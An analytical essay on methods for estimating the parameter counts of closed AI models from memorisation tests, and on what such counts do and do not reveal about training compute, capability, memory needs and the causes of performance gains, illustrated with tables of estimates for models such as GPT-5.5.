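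The test uses 37 texts and passages of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words, with 100 passages of each length per text. Nikolić phrased each request in five ways and counted the answer as correct if any of the five attempts produced the right word. Some models are simply better at guessing words, so the test also includes four obscure recent texts. Accuracy on the famous texts, both before and after subtracting accuracy on the obscure ones, gives 37 × 6 × 2 = 444 numbers for each model. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, then combines them into the single score z that best separates the models. For 19 dense open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, the fitted curve was

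size in billions = 41.2 × e^(0.617z)

An increase of 1 in z means about 1.85 times as many parameters. When Nikolić left out each dense model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size, so half of a model's estimated size serves as one lower bound.

A second bound comes from comparing the closed model directly with dense models. If the closed model is more accurate than a dense model across the 37 texts by more than chance would explain, Nikolić infers that the closed model is larger. In trials on pairs of dense models, about 91% of such inferences were right. The second bound is the size of the largest dense model that the closed model beats in this way, and Nikolić publishes the higher of the two bounds.

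Most frontier models are probably mixture-of-experts models, so the important test was on 16 open models of that kind. All 16 lower bounds were valid but ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. The bound was 405 billion parameters for Kimi K2.5 and 111 billion for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, though both models have about 1 trillion.

Sixteen successes are encouraging but don't rule out errors. Even if one bound in six were too high, a test of 16 models would have about a 5% chance of finding no errors. Nikolić argues that a mixture-of-experts model can't look larger than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, but WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion, had an estimate of 302 billion. Its bound was valid only because the estimate was halved to 151 billion. The second method also compares each closed model with many dense ones, which gives it several chances to produce a bound that is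 too high.

Nikolić gives bounds for 21 closed models. The table compares some of these bounds with the sizes that Li's revised line gives for the same models when run without thinking.

| Model | Lower bound (Nikolić) | Estimate from Li's revised line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 760 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 405 billion | 49 billion |
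| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 billion | 28 billion |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 104 billion | 240 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| GPT-4o | 111 billion | 390 billion |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12 billion | 340 billion |

Other bounds include 405 billion for a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, 217 billion for GPT-5.3 Chat and 104 billion for a preview of Qwen3.6-Max. Nikolić excluded models whose reasoning can't be switched off, such as Gemini Pro and OpenAI's o-series, because hidden reasoning could raise their accuracy.

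The two methods contradict each other for Claude Sonnet 4, because the top of Li's 90% range, about 160 billion parameters, is well below the lower bound of 405 billion. Li's figure is more likely to be wrong, since Sonnet 4 refused to answer most of the obscure questions and is less likely to refuse a request for the next word of *Hamlet*.

A lower bound on a model's size is a safer claim than a point estimate. A model that has memorised a large amount of text must have enough parameters to hold it. A model that fails to recall a text may lack the capacity, but it may also have seen the text too rarely, lost it in later training, or learned not to reproduce it. Those last three causes make a model look smaller than it is, which can make a point estimate badly wrong. A lower bound would still be true, though less informative.

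The bound can still be too high if a developer trained on the famous texts more often than the developers of the 19 dense models did. Nikolić assumes that all models were trained on these texts about equally often. The evidence is that the order of the famous texts from easiest to hardest to complete is similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the obscure texts. This supports only part of the assumption, because a developer that repeated every famous text ten times would improve its model's accuracy on all of them and could leave their order unchanged.

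The bounds are weak evidence of how model sizes have changed over time. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a bound of 111 billion, and Nikolić suggests that OpenAI may have stopped enlarging its models and improved them in other ways. But four of the open models with known sizes have the same bound, and they range from 397 billion to 1 trillion parameters. GPT-5.4 could therefore be more than twice the size of GPT-4o.

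## What a correct parameter count would and would not show

If OpenAI published the exact number of parameters in GPT-5.5, outsiders could check their estimates. But they couldn't tell from the count alone how much compute the model took to train, how capable it is, or whether OpenAI got ahead through pretraining or through RL. Most people who want the number want it to argue about these questions.

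### From size to training compute

Take two imaginary mixture-of-experts models with 1 trillion total parameters each. Model A uses 32 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens, much like Kimi K2. Model B uses 200 billion and trains on 30 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, their pretraining takes

A: 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

B: 6 × 200 billion × 30 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

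Model B takes about twelve times as much compute to train as Model A, although their total parameter counts are equal. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Only Model B exceeds that threshold, so a regulator who knew only the total parameter count couldn't tell which rules applied to each model.

Later training can also raise a model's total compute without adding parameters. Cursor says that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and RL on top of Kimi K2.5. If the other 15% includes the 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP of Kimi K2's pretraining, the total is at least 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly seven times what the rule gives for Kimi K2.

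Epoch AI keeps a list of models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The version that runs to mid-2025 has 33 models, with confidence labels of "high-precision" for nine, "low-precision" for 14 and "speculative" for 10. All ten speculative entries are closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and none of these companies' models has a high-precision label. For eight of the ten, Epoch AI gives no compute figure, only reasons for placing the model above that threshold, such as its performance and the developer's hardware.

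Six of Epoch AI's nine high-precision estimates of training compute combine a parameter count with the amount of training data. The estimates for Grok 2 and Grok 3 use training time and hardware instead, and the developer of Inflection-2 reported its compute directly. So even if GPT-4.1's total parameter count were published, Epoch AI would still need the number of active parameters and training tokens to replace its speculative estimate with a precise one.

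Where such details are missing, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Its estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third of what Ord's factor of ten implies. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because longer reasoning raises their scores.

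### From size to capability

Among current open-weight models, a smaller one often scores higher than a larger one. The table uses scores from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. Its Progress Index puts results from many tests on one scale, using the same kind of statistical model as the ECI.

| Smaller model | Total / active parameters | Score | Larger model | Total / active parameters | Score |
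|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 billion / 6 billion | 320 | Qwen3.8 2.4T | 2.4 trillion / 95 billion | 318 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion / 16 billion | 324 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion / 42 billion | 321 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion / 50 billion | 327 | Qwen3.8 2.4T | 2.4 trillion / 95 billion | 318 |

The first two gaps are too small to prove that the smaller model is better. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 324 at maximum reasoning effort and 319 at the next setting down, with the same parameters. A safer reading is that the two Qwen models are about equal, although one is 13 times the size of the other.

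Size may still help. The largest model on the list, Kimi K3.1 Pro with 2.8 trillion parameters, leads with 341 points, 14 ahead of the next model. A small model gets near the top of such a list only if it does unusually well for its size, so these pairs can't show how much size matters on average.

Li compared the sizes of open-weight models with the scores their developers published, which gives a better guide to the average. Size accounted for 90% of the variation in scores on SimpleQA, the test of factual questions, but only 71% on MMLU and 52% on GPQA Diamond, the science test that depends more on reasoning. The SimpleQA figure is based on just 10 models, and the other two on 30 each. At a given size, scores on GPQA Diamond also rose by about 2 points a month. So we can infer a good deal about a model's factual recall from its parameter count, but much less about its reasoning, especially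 if we don't know when the developer trained it.

A model's release date can matter more to its performance than its size. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Kimi K2.6 at 54 points on its Intelligence Index, 2 more than the larger DeepSeek V4-Pro. A year earlier, the best open-weight model was a version of DeepSeek-V3, with 22 points. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion total parameters, about one and a half times as many as V3, and 32 billion active parameters, slightly fewer than V3.

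### From a change in size to the cause of a gain

A developer that doubles the size of a model usually trains a new base model, and can improve the training text, the design and the post-training at the same time. People still tend to credit the size when the larger model is better. *GLM-5 Scales Up*, a news report from early 2026, says that the Chinese company Z.ai more than doubled the size of its flagship model "to deliver outstanding performance". Li's test of shared mistakes suggests that GLM-5 has a new base model, because when GLM-5 and its predecessor both got an obscure fact wrong, they gave the same wrong answer only about 1% of the time, as unrelated models do. The larger size may have caused most of GLM-5's gain or very little of it.

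It is just as unsafe to infer that a gain between models of equal size must come from post-training. Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 both have 1.04 trillion parameters, but Cursor's breakdown of compute lists K2.5 as a separate stage after K2. DeepSeek-V3, V3.1 and V3.2 are also the same size, and Li infers from their shared mistakes that DeepSeek continued pretraining one base model from version to version. A developer can also train a new base model of the same size from scratch on better text.

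A change in estimated parameter count may not reflect any change in the model's actual size. Li's estimates for Claude Opus without thinking fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 to 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li doesn't conclude that Anthropic shrank the model, because the later versions refuse to answer far more often.

A score by itself doesn't identify the cause either. Raschka points out in *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) that training data, post-training, tools, reasoning settings and inference compute can all affect a score, as can the model's design. To show that post-training caused a gain, a developer would have to confirm that both models share a base model, report the compute used in each stage, and compare the models' scores at equal inference compute.

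The last condition is easy to overlook. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 20 billion active parameters that reads and writes 50,000 tokens uses as much compute as one with 100 billion that processes 10,000. If both models have the same base, comparing them at equal numbers of tokens is enough, but public rankings usually don't equalize even the number of tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lets each reasoning model write as many tokens as its developer allows, and limits other models to 16,384. This is sensible for a buyer who wants to know the best a model can do, but it mixes the effect of training with that of longer thinking.

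Composer 2.5 comes closer to meeting the conditions than most releases, because it shares a starting checkpoint with Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that it scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, six points more than Composer 2. Neither a larger model nor a better starting checkpoint can explain that gain. But Cursor's 85% share of compute covers all its own training, which may include further pretraining as well as RL. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, the company also changed how much effort the model puts into a task, so inference compute may differ too.

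To attribute a gain to pretraining rather than post-training, a developer would give two different base models the same post-training. DeepSeek nearly did this with V4-Flash and V4-Pro, although the two models differ in both size and pretraining compute.

### What the number refers to

A product name may cover several networks, each with its own parameter count. Models called Qwen3.8 have 27 billion, 180 billion and 2.4 trillion parameters. DeepSeek reused the Flash label for a network about twice the size, going from 284 billion parameters in V4-Flash to 552 billion in V4.1 Flash. "The size of GPT-5" was ambiguous from the model's launch in ChatGPT, because the name covered a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that sent each request to one of them.

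Several products can also share one network. Li's test of shared mistakes suggests that GPT-5, its thinking mode and GPT-5 Pro all use the same base model. If so, all three have the same parameter count, and size does not explain GPT-5 Pro's better results on hard problems.

Even for a single open-weight model, the parameter count depends on what it includes. The developer's description of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next leads with 125 billion parameters. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* explains that this leaves out a 51-billion-parameter table with 20 million entries for sequences of two or three tokens, and another 4 billion parameters that help the model draft several tokens at once. Including the table brings the count to 176 billion, and including both brings it to 180 billion. The model looks up entries in the table instead of multiplying by all of them, so the table takes up memory but adds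 very little arithmetic.

Numerical precision causes a different confusion, because storing each parameter in fewer bits makes the files smaller but leaves the count unchanged. NVIDIA (2026) released a version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that stores the experts' parameters in about 4 bits instead of 16. Some other parts keep 8 or 16 bits, so the files shrink by a factor of about 2.7 rather than 4, from roughly 360 gigabytes to 133. Someone who saw only the smaller files and assumed 16 bits per parameter would guess that the model had 67 billion parameters.

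The compression caused almost no loss of quality. NVIDIA compared this version with an 8-bit one on nine tests. Six scores changed by less than a point, and the other three rose by between 1 and 2.5 points. A developer can therefore cut the memory a model needs by half or more without making it noticeably worse.

### What a count does support

The memory needed to hold a model follows directly from its total parameters. At one byte per parameter, models A and B each need 1 terabyte, more than the 0.64 terabytes in a group of eight H100 chips. A needs the whole terabyte even though it uses only 3% of its parameters for any one token, because the next token may use different experts. Each user's text takes additional memory, so 1 terabyte is a minimum.

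A correct parameter count would also put an upper limit on how many facts a model can hold. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, the reanalysis of Li's test, notes that a parameter stored in 8 bits can't hold more than 8 bits of information, so a trillion of them can hold at most 1 terabyte. Experiments have found a lower limit of 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, which would give about a quarter to a half of that total. Those experiments used ordinary networks, so their limit may not apply to a lookup table like Qwen's.

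The computation per token also depends on the active parameters. Model A performs about 64 billion operations per token and model B about 400 billion, roughly six times as many. The cost of running a model depends on both this computation and how the developer serves the model.

### Three figures for GPT-5.5

Li's test has produced three published figures for GPT-5.5: the original estimate, the reanalysis and Li's own revision. The table shows how each, if correct, would compare with the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion for the original GPT-4, the published 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, and the size that the same version of the test gives for GPT-5.

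| | Li's original | Li's revision | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 9.7 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| 90% range | 3.2–29 trillion | 1.5–15 trillion | 0.26–8.3 trillion |
| Compared with GPT-4 | 5.4 times | 2.6 times | 0.8 times |
| Compared with Kimi K3 | 3.5 times | 1.7 times | 0.5 times |
| Compared with GPT-5 | 2.4 times | 2.4 times | 1.1 times |
| Memory at one byte per parameter | 9.7 TB | 4.7 TB | 1.5 TB |
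| Facts at 2 bits per parameter | 2.4 TB | 1.2 TB | 0.4 TB |

If any of the three figures is correct, GPT-5.5 would be too large for the memory of eight H100 chips, even at half a byte per parameter, but at one byte per parameter it would fit in a single GB200 rack, which has about 14 terabytes of memory. It could also store hundreds of times as much knowledge as Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is in English Wikipedia and textbooks together.

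We can't draw the conclusions people argue about, because they depend on whether GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters or 1.5 trillion. The larger figure would make it more than five times the size of GPT-4, and it would look as though OpenAI had returned to making models much larger. If the smaller figure were right, GPT-5.5 would be smaller than GPT-4, which was released three years earlier, and people would cite it as proof that progress no longer requires larger models. We also can't say whether GPT-5.5 is larger than the biggest open-weight models.

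GPT-5.5 comes out larger than GPT-5 in all three versions, but in the reanalysis the difference is only 10%, far less than the margin of error. The versions also start from largely the same questions and answers, so they are not independent. It would therefore be a mistake to combine their ranges and settle on the overlap of 3.2 to 8.3 trillion parameters.

There is one further piece of evidence for the lowest figure, but it is weak. Machine Heart's *Cursor Unveils 1.5‑Trillion‑Parameter Model Trained on 100K GPUs After Musk's Acquisition* reports that Cursor's chief executive described the company's new model as similar in scale to Opus and GPT-5.5. He runs a competing company and has no known access to OpenAI's figures.

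Even the order of the three figures does not reliably show which model took more compute to pretrain. If GPT-5.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, with 16% active as in the leaked description of GPT-4, and OpenAI trained it on 30 trillion tokens, pretraining would take about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it has 9.7 trillion parameters, with 3% active as in recent open-weight models, and OpenAI trained it on 15 trillion tokens, pretraining would take about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than the smaller model would need.

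OpenAI's other disclosures are more useful than any of these counts for the dispute over pretraining and post-training. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.5 has a new base model, and the loss it published for that model is close to GPT-4.5's. Both facts hold whichever count is correct.
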